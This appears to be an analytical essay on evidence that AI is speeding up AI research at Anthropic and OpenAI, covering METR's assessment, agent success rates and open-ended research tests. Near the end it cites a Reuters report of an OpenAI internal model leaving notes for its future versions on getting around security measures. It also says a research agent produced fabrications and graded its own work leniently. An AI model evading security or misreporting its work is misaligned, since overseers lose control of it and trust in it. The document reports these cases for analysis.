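To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

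The sample favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments at which the person could have done better. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a fraction m of the decisions in ordinary research are of the weaker kind. A model with these two success rates would then win

$$0.64\,m + 0.20\,(1 - m)$$

of all comparisons, which is more than half only if m is above 68%. If people choose well more often than that, the model would make things worse by taking over all the decisions. It could still help as a second opinion. The improvement between models is also uncertain, since with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

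### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This measures how long agents run, which may have little to do with how much they achieve. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

To measure success rates, OpenAI has an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, and by November agents were completing on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's November report, agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks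 for inference (running a trained model).

The trend could understate or overstate the agents' improvement because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. It would understate the improvement if researchers now trust agents with harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

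Anthropic reports a higher rate with a different measure. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without corrections.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. Volume of text is a rough measure, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

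### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from the rate at which the company's models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

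| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

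METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case the company has accelerated less than its own index suggests. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic then got a delayed boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

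Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That share is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

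If progress is r times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share q of the increase, then AI multiplies the rate of progress by

$$m_{AI} = \frac{r}{1 + (1-q)(r-1)}$$

With r = 2 and q = 0.8, this is about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure and puts it five months ahead of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast progress. With the lower estimate of r = 1.4, AI's contribution falls to a factor of 1.3.

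Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research effort must have grown by more than this, because AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, and extra research brings diminishing returns. In the growth model of the previous section with λ = 0.5, progress 1.7 times as fast requires nearly three times the research effort. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. By the same calculation, 12 times the effort would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Either the poll figure is too high, or much of the extra speed goes into work that does little to improve the next model.

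Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it covered, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. It also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the assessment harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

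### What the August risk report left out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the gain at less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability.

According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The two numbers don't have to match, because Anthropic's factor compares research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling compares progress with earlier years. Even so, METR concluded that the public report understated the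 acceleration overall, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

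This was METR's second critical review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Such surveys can understate gains as well as overstate them.

### Research without an answer key

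Most of this evidence concerns tasks with a clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and his colleagues introduced a method for testing agents on open-ended research, called shadow evaluation. An agent works on the question addressed in an unpublished paper without seeing the paper or its findings. The paper's authors, who know the problem better than any ordinary reviewer, then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

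The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A Nature Portfolio article for Chinese readers described the set-up. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a modified version of the agent program OpenClaw, with internet access, helper agents and software that simulated peer review. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each task. One task was to find a method for precisely controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network.

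The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a reasonable literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't reconsider when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a larger budget alone would not have helped.

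Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have compared the agent's work with their own solutions. Some experts replied that the scaffold gave the agent too little guidance and that a stricter one would fix part of the problem. Kapoor's team is still improving the scaffold, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which scientists supply both the research direction and the grading criteria, so a poor result can't come from a badly chosen question. The paper also warns that AI reviewers have limitations, and that a write-up may look sound even though nobody ran its experiments as described. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

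These results are compatible with the 97% in the weak-supervision project, because the agents there had a score that showed after each experiment whether they were getting closer. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents can't "hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses" or into recognising that it is time to start over. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar objection to METR's estimate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that developers train models specifically on tasks with checkable answers, so rising scores on such tasks don't show progress in the other skills that research needs.

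In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark forecasts with companies' internal data on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The forecast task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, and the gap was widening. Part of the gap may arise because the forecasts convert an index score into a task length.

### How much of each gain survives

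The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is lossy, which means that part of each gain disappears before it can help with the next. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes one way this can happen. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

When AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the job could get done at most 5 times as fast unless AI also sped up the remaining 20%. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff now have many more ideas than they can pursue.

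A process that loses part of each gain can still accelerate if enough of the gain survives, as in Burtsev's model. Companies can also work on the bottlenecks. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. In a test on past incidents, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

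Anthropic also answers the objection that people still make the most important decisions. It argues that major new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If people spend their time only on setting direction, each can steer far more work. Models may also eventually acquire the research judgement they now lack.

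Forecasts depend heavily on whether that last point is true. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) extrapolates from the speed of progress on checkable problems to AI research, and expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years or even months. Lifland and colleagues all now think AI will probably become useful enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, was more cautious. In July, before METR's assessment came out, he told Schlak that he saw a 10% chance of success within two years and a 50% chance within five.

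### Self-knowledge and surprise in the company data

None of these measurements shows a model using self-knowledge to improve itself. In the training-speed test, Claude rewrites code that trains a small, separate model, which requires knowledge of programs and chips but not of Claude. The agents in the weak-supervision project also experimented on other models. Claude may learn something about how it was built when it edits the code that trains its successors, but it can read that code only as an outside engineer would.

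A company could test whether self-knowledge helps a model improve its own family. It could ask two equally able models from different families to propose improvements to both families, then train on the proposals and compare the results. If each model did better with its own family, self-knowledge might be the reason. Both models would need the same documents, because familiarity with the company's code could produce the same pattern.

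The figures are also poorly suited to finding unforeseen skills, since Anthropic's index can rise quickly without revealing an ability nobody thought to test. The pace did surprise people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability appeared while Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, but the timing doesn't show that AI research produced it. According to the published account, the ability came from more general training, which people had chosen to pursue. AI may have helped it appear sooner by making that training cheaper or faster to develop.

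Schlak cites a Reuters report, based on several sources, that OpenAI employees found notes an internal model had left for future versions of itself on how to get around security measures. If the report is accurate, the model did something its makers had not planned, but nothing in the account suggests that the notes made a later model more capable.

To show that research done by an AI had produced an unforeseen skill, a company would have to trace the skill to a method the AI proposed, then train a comparable model without that method and check whether it lacked the skill. The company would also need a forecast made before the training run to show that the skill was unforeseen.
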